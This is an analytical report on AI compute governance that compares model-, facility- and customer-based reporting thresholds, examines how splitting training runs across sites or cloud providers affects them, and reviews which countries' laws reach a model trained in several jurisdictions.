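Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, about 6,300 times less than the executive order's threshold for clusters. At 30% utilisation, they would take about 670 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. In 100 days they would perform 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half of the 10^23 that the Commission uses as a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose.

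The figure is much lower than it needs to be to find single clusters capable of a frontier run, but it makes sense if the worry is that someone will combine many small clusters or hide chips until they are needed. The draft therefore also treats chips in different places as one cluster if their owner has networked them to work together. This would make the register much larger than the order's, which would have held a few dozen entries at most. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so any university department or small company with three servers would be on it. The registrar would also have to track sales and moves of individual machines.

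### Duties on cloud companies

A customer-based rule requires the compute provider to identify or report anyone using a lot of its computing. Banks have similar "know your customer" duties.

Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers were and to report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce published a proposal in January 2024. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the order's definition of such a model required both more than 10^26 operations and training on a cluster that met the three conditions above. A model that a foreign customer trained on chips in two datacenters, each below 10^20 operations per second, would not have met this definition, however many operations the training took.

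The order told the department to propose rules for these identity checks, and cloud companies had no new duty until the department finished them. Ansari nonetheless writes that the order imposed the checks and so created a working precedent.

California nearly adopted a domestic version in SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed the following month. Operators of clusters with a peak of 10^20 operations per second would have had to record the identity and business purpose of any customer who bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The bill didn't require a cluster's machines to be in a single datacenter. Its successor, SB 53, left out the customer checks.

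Ansari describes a scheme from other researchers in which the cloud company tracks each customer's chip-hours and sends a warning at set fractions of a threshold. At 30% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million H100-hours. A company that set its first warning at a quarter of this would check any customer that had used more than 23 million. The company already records chip-hours for billing, so it wouldn't have to read the customer's data or code.

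Cloud companies could also use software to recognise training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The tests assumed that customers weren't trying to hide anything, and Ansari notes that accuracy also falls when customers spread training over several providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* says that identity checks and workload monitoring are developing too slowly to deal with customers who divide their work this way.

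### The case for each trigger

The argument for counting a model's FLOP is that it comes closest to measuring what regulators care about, the model's capabilities. The Commission admits that the measure is imperfect. But it combines the model's size and the amount of training data in one number, and developers know roughly what that number will be before they start training. The number is the same whether the model is trained on one campus or six.

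Ansari's broader case for regulating computing power is that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Regulators can find the buildings and their power lines, governments can restrict chip sales, and computation can be counted in FLOP. Only quantifiability helps with a model-based threshold. Nobody can tell from a finished model how many FLOP went into it, so the regulator depends on the developer's figure. None of the European, American and British arrangements that Ansari reviewed includes an independent technical check on that figure.

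A better argument for counting facilities is that they are easier to detect. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a grid connection or its own power station, and it exists for months before it produces a model. The regulator can learn about a planned run during construction, even if the developer hasn't decided which model to train. The Commerce Department wanted to know which companies had the hardware to develop powerful models, as well as which were developing them.

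A register of clusters also lets the regulator check developers' reports against their computing capacity. If a company declares one run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a period when its registered cluster could have performed 2.6 × 10^26, the regulator can ask what the remaining 80% was used for, which it would not know to do under a model-based rule alone. The answer may be ordinary, such as serving customers or running experiments.

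Some of those other uses matter even though they add nothing to the model's training FLOP. A cluster that no longer trains anything can run thousands of copies of a finished model, and a thief who steals the weights needs chips to run them. The EU's rule covers the buildings indirectly, because the provider has to secure the model's physical infrastructure, but the Commission has to identify the provider before it can ask about the buildings.

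However, capacity is a poor guide to what the owner is doing. One cluster could be training a frontier model while an identical one answers customers' questions. Ansari points out that power use alone doesn't distinguish training from climate simulations or other heavy computing, and that no published study has measured how often such a test would raise a false alarm. A speed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. On Epoch AI's trend, the power of the largest single site has grown more than sixfold since Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies were over its limits, and newer chips do more work with the same power.

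Customer-based rules fill a gap between rules based on the model and rules based on the facility. The owner of a cluster may have hundreds of tenants, and the developer of a model may own no chips. The cloud company is the only party that knows both who the tenant is and how much computing it has used. Its records can also cover several of its regions, so it can add up a tenant's use across them.

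Some of the largest developers have no cloud company to report them. Google and Meta have trained frontier models on their own chips, and a rule about customers wouldn't apply to those runs unless it also made companies report on themselves. Customer checks are more useful for finding developers that regulators haven't heard of than for monitoring well-known ones.

The table summarises the rules in this section. "Sites added together" refers to one developer's computing at several locations.

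| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | Sites added together? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model: more than 10^25 FLOP in total | Provider of the model | Yes | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Model: more than 10^26, including later training | Developer, for safety incidents | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Model: more than 10^26 | Developer, for safety incidents | Yes | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
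| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Facility: 10^20 FLOP per second, over 100 gigabits per second, one datacenter | Anyone who has or acquires the cluster | No | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal, training runs | Model: more than 10^26 in one run | US companies and persons | Yes, within one run | Not finalised before the order's revocation |
| Commerce proposal, clusters | Facility: more than 10^20 FLOP per second, over 300 gigabits per second | US companies and persons | Possibly, depending on the link | Not finalised before the order's revocation |
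| Draft treaty | Facility: more than 16 H100-equivalents | Governments that join would keep the register | Yes, if networked to work together | Proposal by researchers |
| Cloud reports under Executive Order 14110 | Customer: foreign, over 10^26, on a cluster in one datacenter | US cloud companies | No, for the cluster condition | Proposed January 2024 |
| California SB 1047, customer checks | Customer: buys enough computing to train a covered model | Nobody routinely; operators would have kept records | Not across different operators | Vetoed September 2024 |

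## Would dividing a run take it below the reporting thresholds?

Dividing a run among sites doesn't take it below a model-based threshold, because those thresholds apply to the total FLOP across all sites. It can take each site below a facility-based threshold, and dividing the run among compute providers can leave each provider with a share too small to require a report. The developer must file the same model report either way, but officials have fewer chances to learn about the run from anyone else.

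### One run under three triggers

Suppose a developer trains a model on 120,000 H100 GPUs for 100 days at 30% of their peak speed. The GPUs' combined peak is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second, and the run takes about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The table compares this run with the thresholds in the former US executive order, which were 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster in one datacenter and 10^26 FLOP for a model. The customer column assumes a simple rule that each provider reports any customer that uses more than 10^26 FLOP of its computing.

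| Arrangement | Facility: peak speed of each site | Customer: FLOP from each provider | Model: total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campus, one provider | 1.2 × 10^20 (over) | 3.1 × 10^26 (over) | 3.1 × 10^26 (over) |
| Two campuses, one provider | 5.9 × 10^19 (under) | 3.1 × 10^26 (over) | 3.1 × 10^26 (over) |
| Two campuses, two providers | 5.9 × 10^19 (under) | 1.5 × 10^26 (over) | 3.1 × 10^26 (over) |
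| Four campuses, four providers | 3.0 × 10^19 (under) | 7.7 × 10^25 (under) | 3.1 × 10^26 (over) |

The facility trigger stops applying once a developer splits the GPUs between sites, whatever the reason. A developer that used two campuses because neither had enough power for all the GPUs would have had no cluster to report. Even neighbouring buildings could have gone unreported if officials had counted them separately. Each of Meta's five adjacent datacenters would then have held about 26,000 H100s, a quarter of the threshold.

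The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have caught some divided runs by counting linked machines together wherever they were, but only if the links were faster than 300 gigabits per second. Synchronous training of a frontier model needs far more than that, whereas eight sites using Decoupled DiLoCo might train a trillion-weight model over links of about 34 gigabits per second. A definition based on network speed therefore covers fewer joint runs as low-communication methods improve. The alternative is to define a cluster by whether its chips work together, as the draft treaty does, but then an inspector has to find out what the chips are doing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), a simulation study from the institute behind that treaty, concludes that even a low registration threshold for clusters may not stop a determined developer, though the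 study extrapolates from published experiments to much larger scales.

The customer trigger still applies when a run is split between two campuses if one provider owns both. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a customer's total use at one provider is an upper limit on the size of any single run there. When a run is split among several providers, the upper limit is the sum of the customer's totals at each, and no provider has the others' totals.

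The customer rule in the order was weaker than the one in the table because the order's text (Federal Register, 2023) also applied the single-datacenter condition to cloud reports.

The model trigger applies in every row. It also imposed most of the order's substantive requirements, since developers of covered models had to report their security measures, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. If a developer had split a run, officials would not have received a list of buildings, but the developer would still have had to report the safety information.

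Dividing a run can even push it over a model-based threshold. By Epoch AI's rule for DiLoCo, eight sites need about 1.5 times as much computing as one to produce an equally good model. Training that takes 7 × 10^25 FLOP on one campus would then take 1.05 × 10^26 across eight, and the developer would come under California's law only because it had divided the work. Google's newer results suggest a smaller increase, and synchronous training across fast links would avoid it.

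### The largest campuses against the old cluster threshold

The example run is small by the standards of the campuses now in operation. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure that Rahman also uses. The campus's speed is therefore about

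23 × 2.1 × 10^25 / (30 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP per second

This is nearly twice the former threshold for a cluster. The threshold applied to a cluster's theoretical peak, which is at least as high as the speed of a real training run, so the comparison is cautious. The order didn't specify a numerical precision, but that doesn't matter here because Lee used 16-bit performance and an 8-bit count would be higher.

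Epoch AI has since published larger estimates for the biggest campuses, measured in H100-equivalents. The table converts these to peak speed at 16-bit precision. Its last column gives the fewest separate sites, each no faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, that would together match the campus's speed.

| Campus | H100-equivalents | Peak FLOP per second | Sites at or below 10^20 needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
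| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 15 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 11 |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 8.1 × 10^20 | 9 |
| Prometheus | 770,000 | 7.6 × 10^20 | 8 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 7.6 × 10^20 | 8 |

The figure for Fairwater Atlanta is four times the one from Lee's estimate. The campus has probably grown since then, and a real run reaches only part of the peak speed.

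Dividing a run among any of these campuses would not have kept them off the order's register, because each campus alone is at least seven times over the threshold. The same is true of the sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, which it split among 23 sites only to find power. The run's speed implies an average peak of about 8 × 10^20 FLOP per second per site, and even a 300-megawatt site would reach nearly six times the threshold.

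The register would have listed Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta separately, if both were large enough, but would not have shown that a dedicated network joined them. An official who took the largest entry as the limit on a single training run would have underestimated what Microsoft could train.

The cluster threshold matched the largest sites only briefly. Epoch AI estimates that in September 2024, when the Commerce Department published its proposal, the largest site, Colossus 1, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or almost exactly 10^20 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. A developer splitting a run between two campuses at that time could easily have ended up with both below the threshold. The record has doubled every seven months since then, so the same threshold would now cover many more sites, including some that host only part of a divided run.

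A site just below the threshold of 10^20 FLOP per second would still need about 84 megawatts at Fairwater Atlanta's ratio of computing to power. That is roughly the demand of 67,000 households, using the conversion in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*.

### Structuring

In finance, structuring means breaking a large transaction into smaller ones so that the bank doesn't report it. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is an offence even if the money was earned honestly.

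Heim and colleagues apply the term to a customer who divides a training run among datacenters or compute providers to evade regulation. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes a narrower case, in which a developer uses data parallelism to run several smaller workloads at the same time at different cloud companies. Heim and colleagues also consider developers who complete part of the run at one provider and then move the partly trained model to the next.

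If the parts of a run are done one after another at different providers, each provider handles only part of the total computation but can observe the run's full speed. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes an average speed of about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A customer that computed at that speed for 25 days would have used only a quarter of the threshold, but the provider could see that the customer had been on course to cross it. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate both the speed and the total. Recording speed helps less when the parts run in parallel, because each provider then supplies only a fraction of the run's speed.

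Structuring depends on intent, which is hard to write into a rule about computing. A developer might use three providers to avoid a report, or because no provider had enough free chips, and the providers' records would look the same either way. Banking law can make it an offence to split a cash deposit to avoid a report because honest customers rarely have a reason to split one, but AI developers have several good reasons to split a run. The EU and California add all the parts together, so regulators there don't have to decide why the developer split the run.

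For the same reason, structuring achieves little against the model-based laws now in force. Nobody checks the developer's total against a provider's records, so a developer willing to break the law could report a false number without dividing the run. Structuring would become useful to a dishonest developer once governments start checking developers' reports against providers' records, as Heim and colleagues recommend.

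### Would it take more than ten providers?

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a well-placed threshold would make it impractical to split a run among providers to avoid reporting. They assumed that regulators set the threshold slightly above the computing used to train current models, and that each new generation needs about ten times as much as the last. A developer that wanted to keep every provider below the threshold would then need more than ten of them, and few companies had enough chips.

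The number of providers depends on a simple ratio:

providers needed = R / T, rounded up

where R is the total FLOP of the run and T is the threshold each provider applies. If T is 1.2 times the size of the current model and the next model is ten times the size, R / T is 8.3 and nine providers are enough. The claim of "more than ten" is therefore slightly too high on its own assumptions, though that hardly affects the argument.

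The tenfold jump matters more, and developers have not always made it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure Rahman also lists. That is about three times GPT-4's total but below the 10^26 threshold, so OpenAI would have had no need to divide the run to stay under it. Grok 4, the largest known run in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's comparison, so keeping each provider's share below the threshold would have required about five providers. A developer whose run is only just over the threshold needs two.

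Splitting a training run among providers to stay under a fixed reporting threshold gets harder as runs grow. A run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP needs at least 31 providers to keep each one at or below 10^25 FLOP, but only four to keep each at or below 10^26. Raising the threshold therefore makes splitting easier, though it also spares smaller developers some paperwork.

Finding the providers has probably also become easier since 2024. About 39,000 H100s can supply 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That was around two-fifths of the world's largest site in September 2024 and is now about 5% of Fairwater Atlanta. Many of the chips at such sites are already committed to other customers, but more companies probably own a block of that size now. (Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 FLOP would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but the chip's 16-bit peak implies closer to 38,000.)

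Lost efficiency makes it harder to stay below the thresholds, because the extra computing also counts towards each provider's limit. Suppose a run would take ten times the threshold on one campus, and the developer trains it with low-communication methods at one site per provider. By Epoch AI's rule, ten sites need 57% more computing, so the total becomes 15.7 times the threshold and ten providers are no longer enough. Adding providers raises the efficiency penalty further, so the developer would need 18, with a total of about 17.6 times the threshold. If the penalty is close to zero, as Google's longer experiments with eight learners suggest, ten providers are still enough.

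The claim therefore holds, roughly, for a run ten or more times over the threshold, but not for runs just above it, which a developer could most easily divide to avoid reporting.

### What sceptics say

Several researchers think the fear of hidden training runs is exaggerated. Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own datacenters that could support a frontier run, even one split across several locations. Governments could follow those companies' chip purchases without finding every building. They also argued that the sites would be too large and expensive to build in secret, and that officials could notice the construction work needed to lay fibre between them.

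Outsiders can observe large sites without any legal powers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* includes a satellite image of the Abilene site from September 2025, from which its researchers judged that two buildings were probably fully operational. But a year later, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites in its database held 44% of the world's AI computing, which left more than half unaccounted for. Most of that remainder is probably just uncatalogued.

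The sceptics' cost argument is strong for today's reporting laws and weaker for the strict limits that some researchers want. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 940 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation. If dividing it among ten sites adds 57%, the extra computing would cost around $1 billion at an assumed $2 an hour. No sensible developer would spend that to avoid notifying the European Commission, publishing a safety framework and testing a model it probably tests anyway. Under a treaty that banned the run altogether, the developer would instead be weighing the extra cost against not having the model.

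Dividing a run also doesn't hide it from the developer's engineers. They have to write the software that combines the parts, so they know that there is one model and roughly how large it is, even if no provider does. Heim and colleagues suggest a whistleblower scheme for cases where the developer owns its chips or has close financial ties to its provider, since both companies may then gain from a false report. Such a scheme works better with a model-based threshold, because an engineer who knows that the total is over 10^26 FLOP and that the company has reported less has evidence of a violation. Under the order's cluster definition, the same engineer might have had nothing to report, because the split was legal.

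### Adding up the providers' records

The customer trigger can miss a divided run because the records that could reveal it are split among the providers. Heim and colleagues think one company could fairly easily detect a run spread over its own datacenters, but that several companies would find it much harder to detect a run spread across them. They propose a technical system for exchanging the necessary data privately, and warn that sharing details about customers could raise competition-law problems.

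Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, conclude that cloud providers could probably detect structuring in practice, using a method based on realistic assumptions about what those companies can observe. They add that future changes in how developers train models could invalidate the method. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by contrast, finds that low-communication methods have made parallel structuring much more feasible and that detecting it will be difficult unless cloud companies share information, though it says it is unclear whether anyone will attempt it. The two positions are compatible if the detection method works but governments have not required anyone to use it.

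Requiring each provider to report customers at a fraction of the threshold can close part of the gap without any sharing between companies. If a run uses more than the threshold T and the developer divides it among k providers, at least one must supply more than T / k. Warnings at a quarter of the threshold, as in the scheme Ansari describes, would catch any such run split among up to four providers. To catch a run split among all of the dozen or so companies that Heim and Pilz had in mind, the reporting level would have to be a twelfth of 10^26, or about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

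A customer would reach that level by using 3,250 H100s for 100 days. Plenty of ordinary companies rent that many to run a chatbot or train a modest model, and someone would have to read a report on each of them. A single office receiving the reports could add up each customer's use and investigate only the customers whose total exceeds the threshold, but it would then hold commercially sensitive data on hundreds of firms. It would also need reliable identity checks, since one customer with two accounts in different names would otherwise look like two customers.

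Reinforcement learning may weaken some of the sceptics' reassurances. Their argument about fibre assumes that the sites must exchange a lot of data, which is true of synchronous pretraining but much less so of reinforcement learning. Transformer reported that a shift to this kind of training could remove the need for the large facilities and new cables that make divided runs easy to notice. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that researchers did not yet understand the new methods well enough to be sure.

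## Whose law applies to a model trained in several countries?

Usually several countries' laws apply at once, each to a different part of the work. The country that hosts a campus regulates its buildings and machines, the developer's home country regulates the company, and the countries where customers use the model regulate its sale. The EU's AI Act and the American state laws mostly don't depend on where the chips are, so a developer can't avoid them by training abroad. Copyright law depends much more on where the copying happens, and training abroad has already helped one developer in court.

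International law separates making a rule from enforcing it. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice gave states wide freedom to pass laws about events abroad, but held that a state may not exercise its power inside another country without permission. The EU can therefore fine a company over a model it trained in Texas, but it can't send inspectors into the Texas datacenter unless the United States agrees.

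### Five facts that give a state authority

| Fact | State that gains authority | Example | Effect of splitting the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | The host country | Inspection, energy and security laws | Each host controls only its own campus |
| Where the developer is established | The home country | Court orders for the company's records | None |
| Where the model is sold or used | The market country | EU AI Act | None |
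| Who made the chips | The supplier's country, mainly the US | US export controls | The controls can apply at every site |
| Where the data came from | The country of the people or authors concerned | Data protection and copyright | Each site may need its own legal basis for using the data |

The chips give governments something physical to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy and share easily. They also point out that a few companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and the lithography machines that manufacturing depends on. A government with authority over one of those companies can influence training in countries where it otherwise has no authority.

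A country can have authority over a developer with no chips or offices there if the developer processes its residents' data. In March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about a month and made changes before restoring it. The regulator could keep ChatGPT from users in Italy, but it could not stop OpenAI's chips in the United States.

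### The EU follows the sale

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", according to the text reproduced by Better Regulation. The location of the chips doesn't matter either. A separate clause covers companies outside the EU when people use the output of their AI systems inside it, but it applies to finished systems such as chatbots, not the underlying models.

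The Act defines placing a model on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time (Springlex, 2024). Its recitals, which explain its purpose, mention downloads, physical copies and access over the internet as ways of doing this. A Californian developer that keeps the weights on a server in the UAE and sells access to a Danish company has therefore placed the model on the EU market.

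A provider from outside the EU also has to appoint a representative inside it before the model goes on sale. Article 54 requires the representative to check that the provider has written the technical documentation, to keep a copy for ten years, and to supply information when the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, asks for it. If the representative thinks the provider is breaking the rules, it has to resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The requirement gives the Commission somebody to deal with inside the EU, but no access to a foreign campus.

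A developer can avoid these duties by staying out of the EU market, but another company may still build the model into a product and sell it there. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if the original developer clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, the second company counts as the model's provider. That company may know very little about how or where the original developer trained the model.

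Article 53 of the Act requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including authors' right to opt out of data mining. Recital 106 adds that this applies wherever the copying for training took place, so that a provider can't gain an advantage from lower copyright standards elsewhere. A recital guides interpretation but doesn't create a duty by itself, and Article 53 doesn't make copying in Texas an infringement of European copyright. The Commission can penalise a provider for lacking a proper policy, but a photographer who wants damages still has to find a court that can hear the claim and a copyright law that covers the copying.

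### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as any person who has trained, or started to train, a large enough model, and sets no condition on location. The wording would cover a company in Oslo that trained a model in the UAE and never sold it in California, though a Californian court would probably refuse to apply the law without some connection to the state. The omission matters little at the moment because most American frontier developers have their headquarters in California or do business there.

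New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, applied only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. One datacenter campus in New York would be enough to meet this requirement, even if it supplied only a tenth of a run's computing. Having customers in New York would also be enough, wherever the chips were. A developer with neither campuses nor customers in the state could still dispute whether its engineers in Manhattan were developing the model there.

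The US Constitution limits a state's power to regulate business elsewhere, but less strictly than companies sometimes claim. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers raised nearly all the pigs in other states. Similar reasoning supports a state law that applies to models sold in that state. A law that covered a model with no local sales, staff or chips would be harder to defend.

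The European and Californian laws differ most in what they require before a model is sold. California requires large frontier developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. California's requirement to report critical safety incidents also applies whether or not the model is on sale. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, while the EU maximum for a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover is €600 million.

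### When training abroad defeats a claim

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Stability is an English company, but researchers in Munich and Heidelberg designed the original model, a nonprofit in Hamburg compiled the list of training images, and Stability said that the training ran on a cluster it rented from Amazon outside the UK. Stability accepted that the training used at least some images from Getty's websites.

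Getty's main claim was that this copying infringed UK copyright. UK copyright covers copying in the UK, so Getty had to prove that some of the copying happened there. Getty thought this quite possible, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, because some of Stability's staff and contractors worked in the country. But Getty struggled to work out where each step had happened, partly because Stability had kept limited records. At trial, Stability's witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training had taken place on cloud servers abroad.

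Getty abandoned its training claim shortly before closing submissions. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales' November judgment, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith recorded that Getty accepted it had no evidence of training in the UK. She made no finding on where the training had happened, because Stability hadn't asked for one. A month later, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she dismissed the claim and had the order state that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could suggest the court had ruled on it. The case is therefore a better guide to how hard it is to prove where a company trained a model than to how a court would treat a model trained partly in the UK.

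Getty kept a second claim, based on a rule about goods made abroad. UK law prohibits importing an "infringing copy", and an article that someone made abroad counts as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were such an article. The judge decided or assumed her way through four points:

1. An article can be intangible, so a file of weights could qualify.
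2. If the weights were infringing copies, downloading them to a computer in the UK would count as importing them.
3. The weights were not infringing copies, because they had never contained or stored a copy of a Getty image. This defeated the claim.
4. Customers who used the model on Stability's servers abroad imported nothing, because no copy of the weights came to the UK.

Getty's lawyer had warned that people would copy works abroad and bring the results into the UK. The judge replied that Parliament can't have meant the rule to cover a model that isn't itself an infringing copy. She allowed Getty to appeal because no court had considered the question and reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

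If Getty wins on the third point, the fourth will still protect a developer that keeps its weights on foreign servers and sells only access, which is how most frontier models reach customers. This arrangement gives no protection under the AI Act, because offering access over the internet counts as placing a model on the EU market.

Getty did better where the relevant events took place in the UK. The judge found some trade mark infringement because British users could generate images carrying Getty's watermark. She refused Stability permission to appeal. Getty has also taken its training claim to a federal court in California. Mondaq's *Trademark Law Meets Generative AI* reports that the court refused in April 2026 to dismiss the trademark parts of the case.

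Courts elsewhere have been less willing to treat the location of the servers as decisive. When the Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi, OpenAI objected that its servers were outside India and pointed out that Getty had dropped a comparable claim. Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Delhi High Court rejected the objection in July 2026. The court described storage on American servers as one link in a chain that began with collecting articles from India and ended with answers to Indian users. It worried that a developer could otherwise escape Indian copyright by moving storage abroad. ANI still lost its request for an interim order, because the court thought at that stage that the training probably fell within an exception to copyright. The case hasn't reached a final decision.

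A Munich court took a third approach in November 2025. Mondaq's *AI And Copyright* reports that the court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs in a form users could reproduce, and that this infringed copyright. If the weights contain a copy of a song, that copy exists wherever the weights do, so the place of training matters less. The English judge reached a different result because both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion stored no images.

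### Which campus made the copies?

No court has yet decided a copyright case about a model whose pretraining was split between countries. If a court followed the usual territorial rule, the outcome could depend on how the engineers divided the work.

Stability described its own process in three stages: it downloaded the images, stored them in the cloud, and made temporary copies in the memory of the GPUs. Suppose a developer uses data parallelism between three campuses, and one of them, in Norway, takes 20% of every batch. If the training software assigns passages at random, the Norwegian campus copies about 20% of any author's work in one pass through the data. If the developer goes through the data five times and reshuffles it each time, the share rises to

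1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

Splitting the model's layers between campuses in a pipeline gives a different result, because only the campuses with the first and last layers handle the training text. The developer could put the middle layers in a country with strict copyright law and keep the text out of that country. A claimant would need detailed logs to find this out, and Getty couldn't get them for a much simpler arrangement. In a statement quoted by Pinsent Masons, Getty complained that the lack of transparency requirements makes copyright hard to enforce even for a company with its resources.

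Some developers might use the same flexibility for a better purpose. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that sites could train on private data without moving it to another country. A hospital network, for example, could keep its records on a local campus and exchange only model updates. Gradients can reveal information about the data used to compute them, so a regulator might still want to know what crossed the border.

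### Export controls on chips

American export controls apply to advanced AI chips even when they are made in Taiwan, because the chips depend on American technology. In October 2023 the US extended its licence requirement from China to several dozen other countries, including the UAE but not Norway. A developer could ship one of these chips to Norway without a licence, but would need a licence to move it from there to the UAE.

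An export licence can set conditions on security, reporting and who may use the machines. These conditions still bind the company after the chips arrive, so the US Commerce Department may know more about an American developer's campus in the UAE than about its campus at home, which needs no such licence.

These controls cover the movement of chips. They didn't originally treat renting computing time on a chip as an export, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could still rent them in a third country. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to extend the controls to remote access, but the Senate didn't act on it before that Congress ended. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know that a customer from China, or from certain other countries, is training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.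 The warning didn't cover ordinary commercial training.

Splitting a run makes the gap wider. A customer with access to clusters in three countries could combine them through low-communication training without moving any chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* predicts that export controls will remain relevant, because the new methods let developers use scattered chips but don't reduce the number they need. It suggests that the controls should also cover the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of the chips' memory, since both still limit low-communication training.

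### The attempt to control weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that would have controlled exports of model weights as well as chips. It created the first American export control on the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers don't publish the weights. The threshold was 10^26 operations, and published weights were exempt. The rule also exempted any closed model that had used less computing than the most powerful open model, so the threshold would rise automatically as open models used more computing.

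The rule applied American controls to the weights of a model trained outside the US if the developer used advanced chips that were subject to those controls. A French company that trained a model in France with French staff could therefore have needed American permission to send it to the UAE. Broadly, the rule exempted companies with headquarters in the US and 18 allied countries, including Norway, if they met security conditions.

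This rule would have been hard to apply to a run split between campuses. A run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, would have passed 10^26 about a third of the way through. If the run used data parallelism between campuses, each would have held all the weights, so from then on every campus would have held a controlled item. A developer outside the exempt countries might then have needed a licence to keep synchronising the campuses. With pipeline parallelism, each campus would have held only some of the layers, and it would have been unclear whether part of a model counted as a controlled item.

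Companies never had to comply, because in May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and wouldn't enforce it. The rule remains the most ambitious attempt so far to give one country authority over models trained in other countries. It would have been hard to enforce, since model weights can cross a border over an ordinary internet connection, without the customs inspection that a shipment of GPUs can face.

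### One run on three continents

Suppose a Californian developer splits a 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP training run among three campuses. The US campus does 60% of the work, and campuses in Norway and the UAE do 20% each. The campuses use data parallelism, and the developer plans to sell the model in the EU. The table shows what each authority could do about the run.

| Authority | Demand information | Enter a campus | Fine the developer | Stop something |
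|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | No | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| US federal government | Records that the company controls, with legal grounds; reports under chip licences | In the US, with legal grounds; in the UAE, with its consent | For export violations | Further chip shipments to the UAE |
| Norway | From the campus operator | In Norway | Under its own laws | The Norwegian 20% |
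| UAE | From the campus operator | In the UAE | Under its own laws | The Emirati 20% |
| European Commission | Documents and access to the model | No | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Sales in the EU |

Since January 2025, Norway has required datacenter operators to register with its communications authority and say who owns and runs each site. Officials could learn that the campus exists and check its security. They wouldn't necessarily learn that it was doing a fifth of a frontier run, and the developer's lawyers could reasonably argue that Norway's datacenter rules don't cover the other two sites. Norway is outside the EU, although it adopts much EU law through the European Economic Area (EEA). That matters little here, because the AI Act applies when a model is sold in the EU, wherever it was trained.

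If Norway shut its campus, the developer could continue on the other two. With 80% of the computing left, the remaining work would take about 25% longer. If the UAE shut its campus instead, the remaining work would take 67% longer. If the developer had split the model's layers across the campuses in a pipeline, either country could have halted the whole run by shutting its campus, until engineers loaded a saved copy of the missing layers elsewhere. So the choice between data parallelism and a pipeline also affects how much control each host country has over the run.

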